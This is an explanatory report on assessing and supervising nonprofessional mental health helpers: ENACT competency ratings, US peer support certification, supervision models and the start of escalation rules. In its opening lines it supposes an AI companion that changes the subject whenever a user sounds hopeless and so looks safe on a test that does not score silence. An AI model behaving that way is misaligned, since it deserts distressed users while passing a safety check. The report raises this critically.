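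Anyone who borrows this item for another kind of helper first has to decide whether silence scores Level 2. If it does, a helper who avoids the subject of suicide will never get a harmful score on it. An AI companion that changed the subject whenever a user sounded hopeless would look safe on such a test.

### Experienced helpers, with and without a manual

The 13 helpers in Zurich had far more preparation than the trainees in Nepal, Peru and Uganda. All but one were Syrian refugees, and all had some higher education. They had taken eight days of classes, treated two practice clients under close supervision, and then delivered PM+ to Syrian refugees for about a year and a half. Hemmo and colleagues tested each helper twice in one sitting, first with an open conversation scored on ENACT and then with short role plays on parts of PM+.

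The helpers were competent on 95% of the scores in the role plays based on the manual and on 65% in the open conversation. Harmful scores were rare in both, at 2% and 3%. All 13 helpers were competent at explaining confidentiality and at psychoeducation, but none was competent at asking for the client's own explanation of the problem, which their training didn't cover.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The rater scored the PM+ role plays by overall impression, without a checklist of behaviors, which made a high score easier to get. But the helpers also noticed the difference. Some were unsure how to run a conversation without the steps they knew, and one asked, "Aren't we supposed to do something else first at this point?" Others said everything went too fast and they had more time in real sessions.

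Even with the manual, helpers found the problem-solving technique the most difficult. Hemmo and colleagues attribute this to its seven steps and to the natural urge to give direct advice, which helpers must resist while the client works out a solution.

Assessing suicide risk was again a weak point. About half of the helpers were competent, much better than the 6% in the three-country study, but these helpers had regularly practiced a plan for this situation. Only one suggested a safety plan. One likely reason is that programs screen out people at high risk before referring them to PM+, so the helpers seldom met a suicidal client. This screening makes trials of lay counselors safer, but it also gives the counselors little experience in assessing suicide risk.

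The average ENACT score in Zurich was 2.97, almost exactly the competent level. That average includes six harmful scores: two for empathy and one each for assessing harm, involving family, coping and verbal communication. After 18 months of supervised work, some of these helpers still criticized clients' concerns or interrupted them.

Most conversations with AI companions resemble the open test, because the user hasn't agreed to work through a manual. A good score on a structured exercise would therefore be weak evidence of how a product behaves in ordinary use, just as the helpers' PM+ scores would have been a poor guide to their open conversations.

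### How far raters agree

A score is of little use if it depends on who gives it. Researchers usually measure agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when differences in scores reflect real differences between helpers and near 0 when they reflect only differences between raters. In a study in Nepal, Kohrt and colleagues report 0.88 when expert therapists did the rating and 0.67 when nonspecialists rated their peers.

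These figures are for scores averaged over seven experts or three peers, which reduces the effect of differences between raters. The standard conversion to a single rater gives about 0.5 for an expert and 0.4 for a peer. Most programs can afford only one rater for each role play, so their scores are a rough guide. Such a score is good enough to decide what a trainee should practice next, but it would be a weak basis for refusing someone a job. The figures also don't measure how often two raters would notice the same harmful behavior, which matters most for safety.

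The only rater in Zurich had trained and supervised the helpers himself, and he discussed the scores with the actor before giving feedback. His expectations may well have influenced his ratings. But he also learned from the assessment that a few helpers were better or worse at particular skills than he had thought after working with them for a year and a half. A supervisor who mostly hears about sessions afterward can easily miss such differences.

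The Zurich assessment took 65 minutes per helper and needed both a rater and an actor. Hemmo and colleagues admit this may be unrealistic where money is short. They suggest testing fewer items, rating audio recordings, or having software do some of the scoring, though software that analyzes only words would miss tone and body language.

ENACT measures what helpers do. One of EQUIP's leaders told Partners In Health that direct data on what happens to the helpers' patients are still missing, which is a larger gap in the evidence.

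### What changes from one country to another

Good helping varies from place to place, and programs have adapted ENACT in different ways. The three-country team mostly changed how it taught the skills. Peru's trainers gave more examples of why mental health matters in ordinary health care, and Nepal's added acronyms, which trainees found easy to remember. In Zimbabwe, Wogrin and colleagues combined ten ENACT items with four from WeACT because the peer supporters' clients ranged from small children to 24-year-olds. They dropped items on diagnosis and treatment planning, which weren't part of a peer supporter's job.

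The most extensive adaptation was in South Africa. Spedding, Kohrt and colleagues (2022), in *ENhancing Assessment of Common Therapeutic factors (ENACT) tool*, started again from a list of 204 possible skills, nearly half of them suggested by South African psychologists. Eight other psychologists rated each skill's importance, and the team cut and combined the list to 12 items. Agreement between raters was 0.66 for clinical psychologists and 0.69 for counselors with less training, so raters don't seem to need specialist training to use the shorter scale.

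Nine of the 12 items closely match the Nepali originals. They include empathy, warmth, rapport, active listening, and verbal and nonverbal communication. These skills are the best candidates for inclusion in every version of the scale. The new items describe qualities of the counselor, such as flexibility, cultural sensitivity and being "grounded," which means able to hear about painful experiences without becoming shocked or judgmental. The team also added a score of 0 for "not assessed," because counselors in recordings of real sessions sometimes had no chance to show a skill.

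The psychologists considered three of the original items less relevant: involving family, asking for the client's own explanation, and screening for suicide. Family involvement varies with culture. Relatives often joined sessions in Nepal, Uganda and Liberia, but their presence isn't always a benefit in South Africa. Asking for the client's explanation has had little support elsewhere either. Trainers in the three-country study made it optional, and nobody in Zurich did it competently.

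Suicide screening is harder to leave out. Untrained people did worst at it, and WHO counts dropping the suicide risk assessment from a treatment as an incorrect adaptation. Spedding and colleagues removed suicide screening only from the rating scale, which they recommend using alongside other assessment protocols. A program that adopts their 12 items therefore needs a separate test of whether its counselors ask about suicide.

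## What does peer support certification require?

To become a certified peer supporter in the United States, a person usually needs to have personal experience of mental illness or addiction, complete a course lasting a week or two, pass an exam and sign a code of ethics. Some states also require hundreds of hours of supervised work. Peer certification starts from personal experience, whereas EQUIP tests what helpers do in a role play. Nobody appears to have tested whether certification makes clients safer.

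### The federal model standards

The number of certified peer supporters in the United States grew from about 30,000 to 82,000 in a decade, according to *Peer Support Specialists*, a fact sheet from the federal Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA). Each state sets its own rules, and few accept each other's certificates. SAMHSA published model standards to make the rules more consistent, but states don't have to adopt them.

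Awadalla, del Vecchio and colleagues (2023), in *National Model Standards for Peer Support Certification*, worked from existing state rules and the advice of an expert panel that included peer supporters. Their main recommendations are:

- a description, in the applicant's own words, of living with a mental illness or addiction (or caring for a dependent who has one) and of what helped
- 40 to 60 hours of training, on subjects such as ethics, crisis response, suicide prevention and storytelling
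- an exam that covers only what the course taught
- no more than 120 hours of supervised work, and only in states that already require some
- a signed code of ethics covering personal boundaries, conflicts of interest, confidentiality and the duty to report certain dangers to the authorities
- supervisors who have worked as peer supporters themselves

Much of the document is about requirements that states should drop. It recommends that applicants not need a high school diploma if they can show that they read and speak the language they will work in, and that they not have to abstain from drugs or alcohol. States should leave background checks to employers. A state that still requires its own should look only for offenses that suggest a danger to clients, such as sexual violence, and ignore drug crimes and nonviolent felonies.

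Certification is lenient about criminal records because people who have them often also have the experience of mental illness or addiction that qualifies them for the job. About 44% of people in American jails have a mental illness, and 63% have a substance use disorder. This leniency is compatible with WHO's advice to turn away people with a violent or abusive past, provided that employers screen for it. But 36 state certifications involve no background check, so clients in those states can't infer from a certificate whether the holder has ever hurt anyone.

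Lived experience is the most important qualification and the hardest to verify. Awadalla and colleagues would accept the applicant's word for it, even if the applicant only ticks a box. Medical records would be more reliable, but asking for them would mean requiring a doctor's diagnosis for a role that people in recovery created for themselves.

The exam is also a weaker test than the role plays in EQUIP. Forty-eight state certifications use a written exam, either alone or with an oral one, so in many states a person could be certified without anyone scoring how they talk with someone in distress. Awadalla and colleagues suggest adding case studies and questions based on role play, but they don't propose a list of harmful behaviors like ENACT's.

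### What changed in the 2026 version

SAMHSA's 2026 reissue of Awadalla's *National Model Standards for Peer Support Certification* keeps the same training hours, exam, ethics code and supervision rules. The changes are mostly political. The new version removes a reference to President Biden's mental health strategy, and its preface now ties the standards to President Trump's "Make America Healthy Again" executive order. A standard called "Access for All" replaces the one on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. It keeps the accommodations for disabled applicants but drops the advice to teach about racism and implicit bias, and its examples of high-need communities are now rural and tribal.

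The change most likely to affect practice is the removal of "harm reduction," which means making drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop. In 2023 it was a core training topic that included suicide and overdose prevention, but now only those two remain. SAMHSA still supports medication for addiction and opposes abstinence requirements, so someone who takes methadone can be a peer supporter under either version.

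### How far states depart from the standards

Washington State adds substantial requirements of its own. The Department of Health's *WSR 25-21-015* (2025) contains the rules in force since November 2025, and *RCW 18.420.050*, in the Revised Code of Washington, sets the exam requirements.

| | Federal model standards | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Lived experience | Applicant's own account, with no minimum time in recovery | Applicant's statement of at least one year in recovery, or of being the parent or guardian of a youth who has received services |
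| Training | 40 to 60 hours | 80 hours |
| Exam | Format left to the state | One oral and one written |
| Supervised work | At most 120 hours | At least 1,000 hours |
| Supervisor | An experienced peer supporter | An experienced peer supporter or, until July 2028, a clinician |

A thousand hours is about six months of full-time work, more than eight times the federal maximum, but only 12 of those hours have to be meetings with a supervisor. Trainees can be paid and their certificate is free, which lowers the barrier. The state's recruitment flyer, Washington State Department of Health's *Be the change you want to see* (2025), tells applicants that "your lived experience is the only experience needed" to start the course.

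*States' Alignment with SAMHSA Model Standards for Peer Support Certification* (Boss, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) reports that 31 states require no supervised work, 11 require 500 hours and three require 2,000, the maximum. Training requirements vary less, with 36 of 51 certifying bodies asking for 40 to 60 hours.

States that require work experience before training say it tests an applicant's commitment and fit. Boss and colleagues found no evidence for this and point out that the requirement reverses the usual order of training and practice. Student doctors and teachers do supervised practice as part of their training. A peer supporter who works for months before the course may pick up bad habits. Michigan doesn't require supervised hours, but it admits only people who already have a peer support job. It used to train people without one, and they became what one official called "a glorified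 volunteer force."

Some certifying boards are moving toward the federal standards. IC&RC, a consortium of boards, requires 500 hours of work for its older peer credential, but it has created an entry-level credential too. IC&RC's *Peer Recovery Associate (PR-A)* requires at least 40 hours of training and no more than 120 hours of supervised work.

### The conditions for Medicaid payment

Certification is voluntary in most states. In Washington, anyone may offer peer support without it, as long as they don't use the title "certified peer support specialist." Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, is usually the reason peer supporters need a certificate. Washington's flyer lists the right to bill Medicaid as the first reason to get certified.

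In a letter to state Medicaid directors, CMS (2007), the federal agency in charge of the program, set three minimum conditions for paying peer supporters:

1. A "competent mental health professional," as the state defines one, supervises them.
2. Their work is part of an individual plan of care with specific goals and measurable results.
3. They complete the state's training and certification, and continue their education afterward.

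Many states took the first condition to mean that only clinicians could supervise. A letter published by NAMI (2025), the National Alliance on Mental Illness, asked the agency to let senior peer supporters supervise, and described the wording as a constraint in 30 states. The agency's Medicaid center, CMCS, agreed in June 2024. Its *Frequently Asked Questions on Medicaid and CHIP Coverage of Peer Support Services* (2024) confirms that an experienced peer supporter can supervise others without a license or formal clinical training.

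Washington also requires peer supporters who serve Medicaid patients to work in a licensed or approved agency, according to the Washington Administrative Code's *Certified Peer Specialist*. Their clients therefore have an agency, a supervisor and a care plan as well as a peer supporter. An uncertified peer supporter in private practice may have none of these. If Medicaid clients are safer, that may be due more to these arrangements than to the certificate.

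### What a peer supporter may not do

Under Washington's rules, peer supporters can't do clinical work, such as assessing, diagnosing or providing counseling for mental health conditions or addictions. They can help clients find treatment, rebuild a social life, learn everyday skills or speak up for themselves, and they can put clients who want a clinician in touch with one. They may work only with people who have chosen to see them.

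Suppose a client says he has hardly slept for a week, is full of energy and has spent his savings. A psychiatrist might suspect mania. A peer supporter who once had a manic episode might well recognize it too, but she isn't allowed to tell him he has bipolar disorder. She could tell him what happened to her when she stopped sleeping, and offer to go with him to see a clinician that day.

Clients also have to know what kind of help they are getting. Before starting, a Washington peer supporter gives each client a written statement that explains how peer support differs from clinical services, and both of them sign it. The statement includes the peer supporter's credential number, and a trainee's must also include the supervisor's name and contact details. If the client is in acute crisis, the paperwork can be completed at a later session.

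The line between peer support and clinical care is less clear in practice. Peer supporters may not assess mental health conditions, yet Washington requires them to take suicide prevention training that includes screening. Since July 2025, those who respond to crises have also had to take a further course, according to *Operationalizing Peer Support (OPS)*, a bulletin from the state's Health Care Authority. The rules also forbid counseling but allow "nonclinical treatments," so it is unclear whether a peer supporter could offer behavioral activation, the treatment that nurses and midwives gave in SUMMIT.

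### Why talking about yourself is a skill

Peer supporters share their own experiences as part of the method, while therapists usually say little about their own lives. An older Washington rule, *WAC 246-341-0724*, included this sharing in its definition of peer support, as a way "to build alliances" with clients. SAMHSA defines peer support as "offering and receiving help." This mutuality distinguishes it from treatment. A client who hears how a peer supporter got through her first month without alcohol gets evidence, from someone who isn't looking down on him, that it can be done.

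Sharing personal experience is also easy to do badly. Anvari, Kleinman and colleagues (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Training Peer Recovery Specialists in Behavioral Activation*, adapted the ENACT rating scale for American peer supporters, with help from an experienced one. On their scale, a helper gets the harmful score for dominating the session with a personal story, or for playing down the client's problem by describing how she dealt with the same thing. Sharing some relevant experience is a basic skill, and asking the client what he makes of it is an advanced one. The same story about a relapse could earn the lowest score or the highest, depending on whether the conversation returns to the client.

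Lived experience alone doesn't teach anyone how to support a peer. It may even make it harder, since people who recovered one way can push others toward the same path. This is a good reason to train peer supporters, though it doesn't justify any particular number of hours. An AI companion has no recovery of its own to talk about, so it's unclear whether it could be a peer at all.

### Protecting clients or creating junior clinicians

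Officials in states with stricter rules told Boss and colleagues that their standards were higher or better for consumer safety. The researchers concluded that these claims "are unsupported by available data," and that the differences between states owe more to history and belief. The same criticism applies to the federal standards. The 120-hour limit came from expert opinion and existing practice, and officials in stricter states reasonably objected that nobody had shown it would improve their workforce.

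A better case for certification is that it makes peer supporters accountable. Employers know that applicants have covered the basics, and clients have somewhere to complain. Awadalla and colleagues recommend an anonymous complaints process and a board of certified peer supporters, independent of the certifying body, to review breaches of the ethics code. But Boss and colleagues could not find out how many states have such a process, and at least two states said they lacked the resources to handle the complaints they received.

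Critics of certification argue that it changes peer support, which began as informal help between people with the same troubles. The recovery movement warned early on about formalizing it, and some states' policies have since supported the criticism. Virginia makes peer supporters who work for Medicaid providers register with its Board of Counseling and submit a report that covers malpractice payments. Arizona requires peer supporters to also qualify as behavioral health technicians or professionals. Washington used to call them "peer counselors," a title many peer supporters dislike because counseling is a clinical job.

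Long requirements also keep people out. Applicants may not be able to afford months of low-paid work before certification, and all but six states require a high school diploma or its equivalent. This may exclude people whose experience is closest to that of the clients. But Iowa, which had few formal requirements, had inconsistent services and trouble with Medicaid payment.

The two sides are often talking about different requirements. A signed explanation of the role, a supervisor to call and Washington's permanent ban on sexual contact with former clients protect people without making the helper more clinical. Requiring a malpractice report is harder to justify for someone who has never been a clinician. The number of hours is the most disputed requirement and the one for which neither side has evidence.

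### What studies show about skills and outcomes

Anvari and colleagues tested the skills of 20 peer supporters, most of whom worked with people who use drugs. All were certified or working toward certification. Each did a 10- to 15-minute role play with an actor before and after a two-hour online class on general helping skills and behavioral activation. Coders scored seven ENACT items from 0 (harmful) to 4 (advanced), for a maximum of 28. Helpers who showed no basic skill on an item but did nothing harmful scored 1.

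The average total for general skills was 14.2 before the class and 16.55 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These peer supporters had three years' experience on average, and their average of about two points per item means they typically showed some of the basic skills but not all. Behavioral activation scores rose clearly, from 2.4 to 4.3 out of 8, and more so among people with longer experience. However, participants were instructed to discuss values and activities in the second role play, and the coders were scoring those same topics, so some of the gain may come from the instructions.

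The seven items did not include confidentiality or suicide risk assessment, the skills on which untrained helpers in Nepal, Peru and Uganda most often scored as harmful. The study therefore can't show how these peer supporters would respond to a suicidal client. It also didn't compare certified people with uncertified ones.

The evidence on outcomes is more encouraging, but it concerns peer support in general. SAMHSA's fact sheet credits peer support with fewer returns to the hospital, more engagement with services and more hope. CMCS also credits it with fewer emergency visits and less involvement with the criminal justice system. These are reasons to offer peer support, but they don't show that certified peer supporters get better results or do less harm than uncertified ones.

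Both versions of the federal standards include the claim that training and certification "may enhance adult recovery outcomes" for peer supporters and their clients. For this, the 2026 version cites a statewide survey about the benefits of working as a certified peer specialist, in which 60% of respondents reported relying less on public assistance or leaving it altogether. A survey like this can show that the job is good for the people who do it, but not what would have happened to their clients if the helpers had never been certified.

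In July 2025, Washington replaced its 40-hour course with 80 hours of training and 1,000 hours of supervised work. Researchers could partly test the effect of the stricter requirements by comparing complaints and clients' hospital admissions before and after the change, if the state recorded both the same way throughout.

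## How are nonprofessional helpers supervised?

Most lay counselors meet a supervisor every week or two to review their cases. They start with one or two clients under close watch and take on more as they improve, but supervision is supposed to continue for as long as they do the work. Researchers have rarely tested how much supervision is enough. The most direct evidence comes from a trial in Malawi, where clinics got better results when outside experts also checked on the local supervisors.

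### What a supervisor does

A supervisor catches errors, corrects drift, decides what to do in hard cases and supports the helper. Drift is when a helper gradually departs from the method they were taught. Counselors may not notice their own drift, because each change is small. Murray and colleagues give the example of a counselor who spends session after session on relaxation and never moves on to the next part of the treatment. A supervisor who reads the session records can see this quickly.

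Some departures from the manual are useful, and supervision gives someone who knows the treatment well a chance to check them. A counselor in Zambia couldn't shift a client's belief that "I am not worth anything." The supervisor asked exactly what the counselor had tried, heard that the client was religious, and suggested asking the client what God would say about this thought. The supervisor then discussed the idea with the expert who had trained them, and they agreed that it fit both the treatment and the local culture.

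Counselors also need support themselves, since many live with the same poverty, illness and violence as their clients. For *Task Sharing or Task Dumping*, Jacobs, Myers and colleagues (2020) interviewed 18 counselors in South African clinics. One recalled that "before I used to take on the whole world" and said they had learned to avoid burnout through weekly talks with a supervisor.

### The apprenticeship model

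Murray and colleagues train lay counselors much as a trade trains apprentices. Their model involves three groups of people. Trainers are experts in the treatment and usually come from abroad, supervisors are local people with a more advanced role, and counselors see the clients. After selection, the process runs roughly like this:

1. Counselors and supervisors take the same course. Supervisors also learn how to give feedback, run a group and ask questions instead of handing out answers. A few days in, they begin coaching the role plays while a trainer sits beside them.
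2. Within a week or two of the course, supervisors lead practice groups, which are more role plays without clients. A trainer calls each supervisor every week.
3. Each counselor takes one or two pilot cases. The supervisor takes at least one as well, ideally starting a week or two earlier, so as to run into the difficulties first. At this stage the supervisor may tell a counselor exactly what to say in the next session.
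4. The supervisor and trainer decide whether the counselor is ready for more clients. Regular group supervision continues, and the supervisor relies less and less on the trainer.

The trainer is often thousands of miles away, so the model depends on accurate reporting. A supervisor who says "the role-play went well" gives the trainer almost no information. Trainers want a description detailed enough to "see a video" of what happened, including what the counselor said and what feedback the supervisor gave. Supervisors later ask counselors to describe their sessions in the same detail.

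Many of the projects also track symptoms. The client answers 10 to 15 questions at each session, and the supervisor uses the answers to decide what should come next. If a client is still avoiding reminders of a traumatic event, for example, the supervisor may suggest another session on facing them gradually.

Some programs supervise beginners even more closely. *Challenges and opportunities for implementation and dissemination of a task-sharing counselling intervention* describes a South African program in which a supervisor sat in on counselors' sessions, through all eight parts of the treatment, until the counselors were competent. After that, they had weekly group supervision and could phone the supervisor at any time. When counselors resigned, their replacements first worked alongside an experienced counselor.

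The model takes a lot of time and is vulnerable to the loss of a single person. Projects typically train only two to four supervisors, and the training makes them more attractive to other employers. In Thailand, some of Murray's group set up a twice-monthly lunch meeting for supervisors, partly to give them a reason to stay. Supervisors also have to share a language with the trainers, usually English, which rules out many good candidates.

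Murray and colleagues base their recommendations on their own projects and on studies of professional training, mostly in rich countries. In one of those studies, the amount of supervision therapists received predicted their skill and fidelity better than the type of training did. This fits the model, but therapists who get more supervision may also be more motivated or have better employers.

### How SUMMIT supervised its nurses and midwives

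Singla and colleagues used a similar apprenticeship in SUMMIT. Both nonspecialists and specialists treated their practice patients during an eight-week internship under a senior clinician.

From then on, the two groups had different supervision:

| | Nonspecialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Regular meetings | With the senior clinician, weekly to bimonthly | With other specialists, weekly to monthly |
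| Help with a problem | From the senior clinician, in supervision | From the senior clinician, on request |
| Review of recordings in supervision | Monthly | Not part of the routine |

At the monthly reviews, the clinicians and the nonspecialists rated recorded sessions together on a 20-item scale. The scale covered skills specific to the treatment, such as setting an agenda, and general ones, such as being nonjudgmental. Rating a session together shows nonspecialists what their supervisor listens for, which should help them notice their own mistakes.

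Independent raters also scored at least 5% of all sessions, from both groups, and providers who scored too low on particular items got refresher training. With an average of 6.2 sessions per patient, 5% is about 380 recordings, or nearly six for each of the 67 people who gave the treatment. That is enough to reveal a provider's habits, though a single harmful remark could easily be missed.

The nonspecialists followed the manual more closely than the specialists. Singla and colleagues suggest that the nonspecialists' more structured supervision may be the reason, but they point out that specialists with years of practice may be less strict about following a protocol. The trial can't separate these explanations.

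Small departures from the manual may do patients little harm, since fidelity in SUMMIT wasn't correlated with their symptoms. But helpers in the trial got retraining if their fidelity dropped, so the result is little evidence of what happens when helpers drift from the manual for years without correction.

### How supervisors find out what happened in a session

Supervisors can review a session by asking the counselor about it, watching it, listening to a recording, or having other counselors help with the review. They can also have the counselor act out part of a session.

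| Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counselor's own report | A form and a few minutes | Mistakes the counselor didn't notice or would rather not mention |
| Live observation | The supervisor's time and travel | How the counselor behaves when nobody is watching |
| Recordings | Listening time, clients' consent and secure storage | Body language, and any session nobody plays back |
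| Role play | The supervisor's time | How the counselor handles real clients |
| Peer review | Other counselors' time | Errors the whole group makes, and anything counselors hide from each other |

Having counselors report on their own sessions is the cheapest way to monitor their work, but also the least reliable. Murray and colleagues note that, in Western studies, therapists' self-reports agreed poorly with objective ratings. They still have counselors fill in a form after every session so that a supervisor can see which techniques the counselor covered and whether the counselor checked on the client's safety.

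Live observation may be the most accurate method, but some clients don't want a stranger in the room. Murray and colleagues find that clients accept it more readily if the supervisor explains that she is there to observe the counselor. In southern Iraq, supervisors commonly sit in, particularly when the counselor and client are of different sexes.

Using more than one method of supervision can show how reliable each one is. *Management of Depression in Chronic Care Patients Using a Task-Sharing Approach* (Kathree, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a program in ordinary South African clinics. Counselors rated their own sessions on a checklist, and their supervisor, a psychological counselor, completed an assessment for comparison. If a counselor ticked "conducted a risk assessment" but the supervisor had seen none, that counselor would need closer supervision. The supervisor observed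 each counselor at least three times and gave extra help where needed.

After that, supervision took place mainly in a group, where counselors handed in their statistics and described any difficulties. This is a sensible way to save money, but supervisors then rely more on self-report later, when drift is most likely to have set in.

*An evaluation of a combined psychological and parenting intervention for HIV-positive women* describes a trial plan with four checks on counselors throughout. Counselors complete a checklist for every module, a psychologist scores a sample of recordings and periodically sits in on sessions, and an independent assessor scores another sample. The independent assessor is useful because supervisors who trained the counselors may be inclined to see what they taught. Few routine services could afford all four checks. For most of them, recordings are probably the best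 compromise, since a supervisor can listen without traveling and counselors can't predict which session the supervisor will choose.

### What happened when the Friendship Bench lost its supervisors

The Friendship Bench in Harare started with three layers of supervision. *Problem-solving therapy for depression and common mental disorders in Zimbabwe* (Chibanda, Mesu and colleagues, 2011) describes the pilot, in which ten lay health workers delivered the treatment after eight days of training. A nurse with counseling training met them as a group for an hour every week. A clinical psychologist saw them for an hour every two weeks, and a psychiatrist for 45 minutes every four weeks. Although the program was meant to cost almost nothing, it gave the workers nearly seven hours of supervision every four weeks.

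*'Opening up the mind'* (Abas, Bowers and colleagues, 2016) reports that between 2009 and 2012 the program lost both the nurse and the psychologist, and the psychiatrist's visits fell from weekly to monthly. (The weekly visits presumably included seeing patients, since the psychiatrist's group supervision had been monthly from the start.) In 2010 a volunteer counselor took over the supervision, with some help from trainee psychologists. When donations allowed, the program paid her travel costs or a salary of up to $500 a month.

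The service survived, and almost all of the health workers stayed. They credited much of this to support from each other and from more senior staff. Every Wednesday, each of them reported on a case or on problems in the community. "If you make a mistake you are corrected," one said. In 2013, they still asked the supervisor for advice or a further assessment in more than a third of the visits with usable records.

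Abas and colleagues concluded that the health workers still needed weekly supervision despite their years of experience. Their supervisor needed it too, and told the researchers that she had "no structure or system" to support her with difficult clients. She was supposed to know what to do when the health workers didn't, but she and many of them felt undertrained in handling suicidal or hostile clients.

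Poor records made her job harder. Even in 2013, the year with the best records, they showed whether the health worker had referred the patient onward for only 656 of 1,204 visits. Nobody recorded sessions in people's homes. Few patients appeared to come back for a full course, but Abas and colleagues couldn't tell how many had stopped and how many had kept seeing a health worker in unrecorded sessions. A supervisor with the same records would have had trouble noticing when a depressed client stopped coming.

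The case for weekly supervision here comes from interviews and focus groups with the people involved, only one of whom was a supervisor. Nobody compared health workers who had weekly supervision with others who didn't. Still, the health workers were mature, respected women who had been doing the same job for years and might have been expected to say they could manage alone.

The city's health department later restored the missing levels of supervision by training its district health promotion officers to supervise the health workers' counseling. A psychologist began giving the officers weekly support. The officers supervised in addition to their ordinary duties, an arrangement that had problems in South Africa.

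### Task dumping

Jacobs and colleagues' interviews were part of Project MIND, a trial of a three-session treatment for depression and problem drinking in clinics for people with HIV or diabetes. Eight clinics got an additional counselor who worked only on this treatment. In another eight, an existing counselor delivered it on top of their usual work, such as HIV testing and encouraging patients to take their medication.

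Supervision was the same for both groups. Each counselor met with a psychological counselor for up to an hour a week. This supervisor had a four-year degree and received weekly supervision from a psychologist. They talked about how the counselor was coping, went through cases and dealt with practical problems. The supervisor had already scored recordings of the counselor's sessions, so they could rehearse the counselor's weak skills. Sometimes the counselor played a difficult patient and the supervisor showed another way to respond.

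Existing and additional counselors were meant to have the same supervision, but all ten of the existing counselors whom Jacobs and colleagues interviewed had trouble keeping to the schedule because patients were waiting. None of the eight additional counselors reported this problem.

Many counselors felt that the clinics were "dumping" tasks on them without recognition or reward. They earned little more than the minimum wage, and one complained that "your targets are increasing, but money wise it is not increasing." Nurses interrupted sessions and treated the counselors as unimportant. When a counselor spent an hour with one patient, colleagues had to deal with everyone else in the queue.

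The problem may be worse than the interviews suggest. Eleven of the 29 counselors invited declined because of work, and they may well have been among the busiest. Jacobs and colleagues recommend changing counselors' job descriptions and targets before giving them this work. Supervision seems to require these changes, because a clinic under pressure will put waiting patients ahead of a meeting about patients already seen.

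### Supervision by phone

Travel is one of the main costs of supervision in rural areas. In western Kenya, teachers and community health volunteers work in groups of three to treat children affected by trauma. Their supervisors are former lay counselors who visit at least four times during each eight-week course of treatment. The protocol *Applying human-centered design to maximize acceptability, feasibility, and usability* calls these visits "costly and time intensive," so the researchers looked at how much of the supervision could be done by phone.

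Triplett, Johnson and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 counselors and three supervisors for *Understanding Lay Counselor Perspectives on Mobile Phone Supervision in Kenya*. Phones helped when a counselor got stuck. One described calling during a session and getting an answer quickly enough to carry on, which a weekly meeting could not provide. Calls also let counselors talk privately. One supervisor found that in a group "everybody wants to be perfect," whereas counselors were more open about their sessions in individual calls.

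But supervisors couldn't see body language or demonstrate a technique. This mattered most for the hardest parts of the treatment, such as helping a child describe a traumatic event. Calls were often short because airtime was expensive. Batteries ran out, rain disrupted the network, and six of the 24 counselors had no smartphone.

Some counselors also worried that colleagues would cut corners if nobody visited. One compared it to sending a worker to weed a field: "He'll just tell you he's weeded. And if you go you get grass." A supervisor who phones still relies on the counselor's own account of the work, even if the supervisor asks good questions.

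The team then worked with the counselors and supervisors to write a page of guidelines, such as finding a spot with good reception and agreeing on call times in advance. *Co-developed implementation guidelines to maximize acceptability, feasibility, and usability* (Triplett, Mbwayo and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 counselors who had started before the guidelines existed with 30 who discussed them with a supervisor for about half an hour. Those who had the guidelines rated phone supervision as more acceptable and easier to use. They didn't rate it as clearly more feasible, perhaps because advice can't do much about a weak network.

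Both groups still had in-person visits, and the researchers measured counselors' opinions rather than their skills. The study therefore supports using phones between visits, but it doesn't show that a program could drop the visits.

### Has anyone tested how much supervision is enough?

Weekly supervision is the norm in trials, but little direct evidence supports it. *Lay Counselor Delivery of Trauma-Focused Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (TF-CBT)*, a systematic review of ten trials, found that all ten provided ongoing supervision. Seven of the eight trials that reported its frequency provided it weekly.

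Published accounts often leave out details of supervision. *Training and supervision of lay mental health workers in community-based interventions*, a review of programs in East Africa, lists the frequency of supervision in some of them as "not specified." *Peer Mentor Training and Supervision for a Digital Adolescent Depression Treatment* reports that evidence is limited on how best to supervise peers who support users of digital treatments. Jacobs and colleagues say their study couldn't determine how much supervision counselors need.

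The SHARP trial in Malawi varied supervision by adding a layer in some clinics. *Implementation strategies to build mental health-care capacity in Malawi* (Yanguela, Pence and colleagues, 2024) describes ten clinics for chronic diseases that began screening patients for depression. The guidelines recommended Friendship Bench counseling for milder symptoms and antidepressants for more severe ones. Each clinic had an "internal champion," a nurse or clinical officer who trained colleagues, kept the records and supervised the counselors.

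Five of the clinics, chosen at random, also had a visit every three months from health ministry officials and an experienced Friendship Bench trainer. According to *Ingredients for success*, a later paper on the same trial, the visitors observed the service, audited the paperwork and gave feedback to the champion and the clinic's managers. In effect, they supervised the supervisor, something the volunteer in Harare had lacked.

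| Patients whose depression had remitted | Champion only | Champion and outside visits |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | 36% | 55% |
| After 12 months | 45% | 68% |

The difference is large for four visits a year. Studies from other countries suggest that about 53% of people with depression recover within a year without treatment, so the clinics with only a champion may have achieved little by then. Yanguela and colleagues estimated that the visits would add only about $10,400, or 8%, to the $134,900 first-year cost of a program covering half of Malawi's districts.

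With only ten clinics, however, one unusually good or bad manager could have shifted the result for a whole group. The visits covered the entire depression service, including how clinicians prescribed antidepressants, so better counseling may explain only part of the benefit. SHARP also can't show whether counselors need to see their own supervisor every week or every month. It does suggest that a program shouldn't leave a local supervisor to work alone, even if it can send someone only four times a year.

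## When must a helper bring in someone with more training?

A helper must bring in someone with more training when a client may soon attempt suicide, might hurt someone else, reveals child abuse, seems out of touch with reality or isn't getting better. Good programs decide in advance when the helper must call someone, whom to call, how quickly and what to do in the meantime. Studies in Zimbabwe and North America suggest that many people with suicidal thoughts can keep seeing a lay counselor, as long as specialists can step in. It is harder to say when a helper should send police or an ambulance to someone who doesn't want them.

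### The four parts of an escalation rule

An instruction to "refer suicidal clients" leaves the helper to decide who counts as suicidal, whom to call, whether the call can wait and whether it is safe to leave the client alone. A usable rule specifies all of this in advance. WHO's *Problem Management Plus (PM+)* (2018), the manual for the five-session treatment that the helpers in Zurich delivered, contains one such rule. WHO (2024) gives another in its suicide risk form for nonspecialists, and *The Friendship Bench programme* (2015), the plan for the Harare trial, gives a third.

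| | PM+ | WHO's risk form | Friendship Bench trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A plan to end one's life in the next two weeks | Current thoughts of suicide, a plan or steps toward it; or recent thoughts in someone who is now extremely distressed | Suicidality or a very high symptom score |
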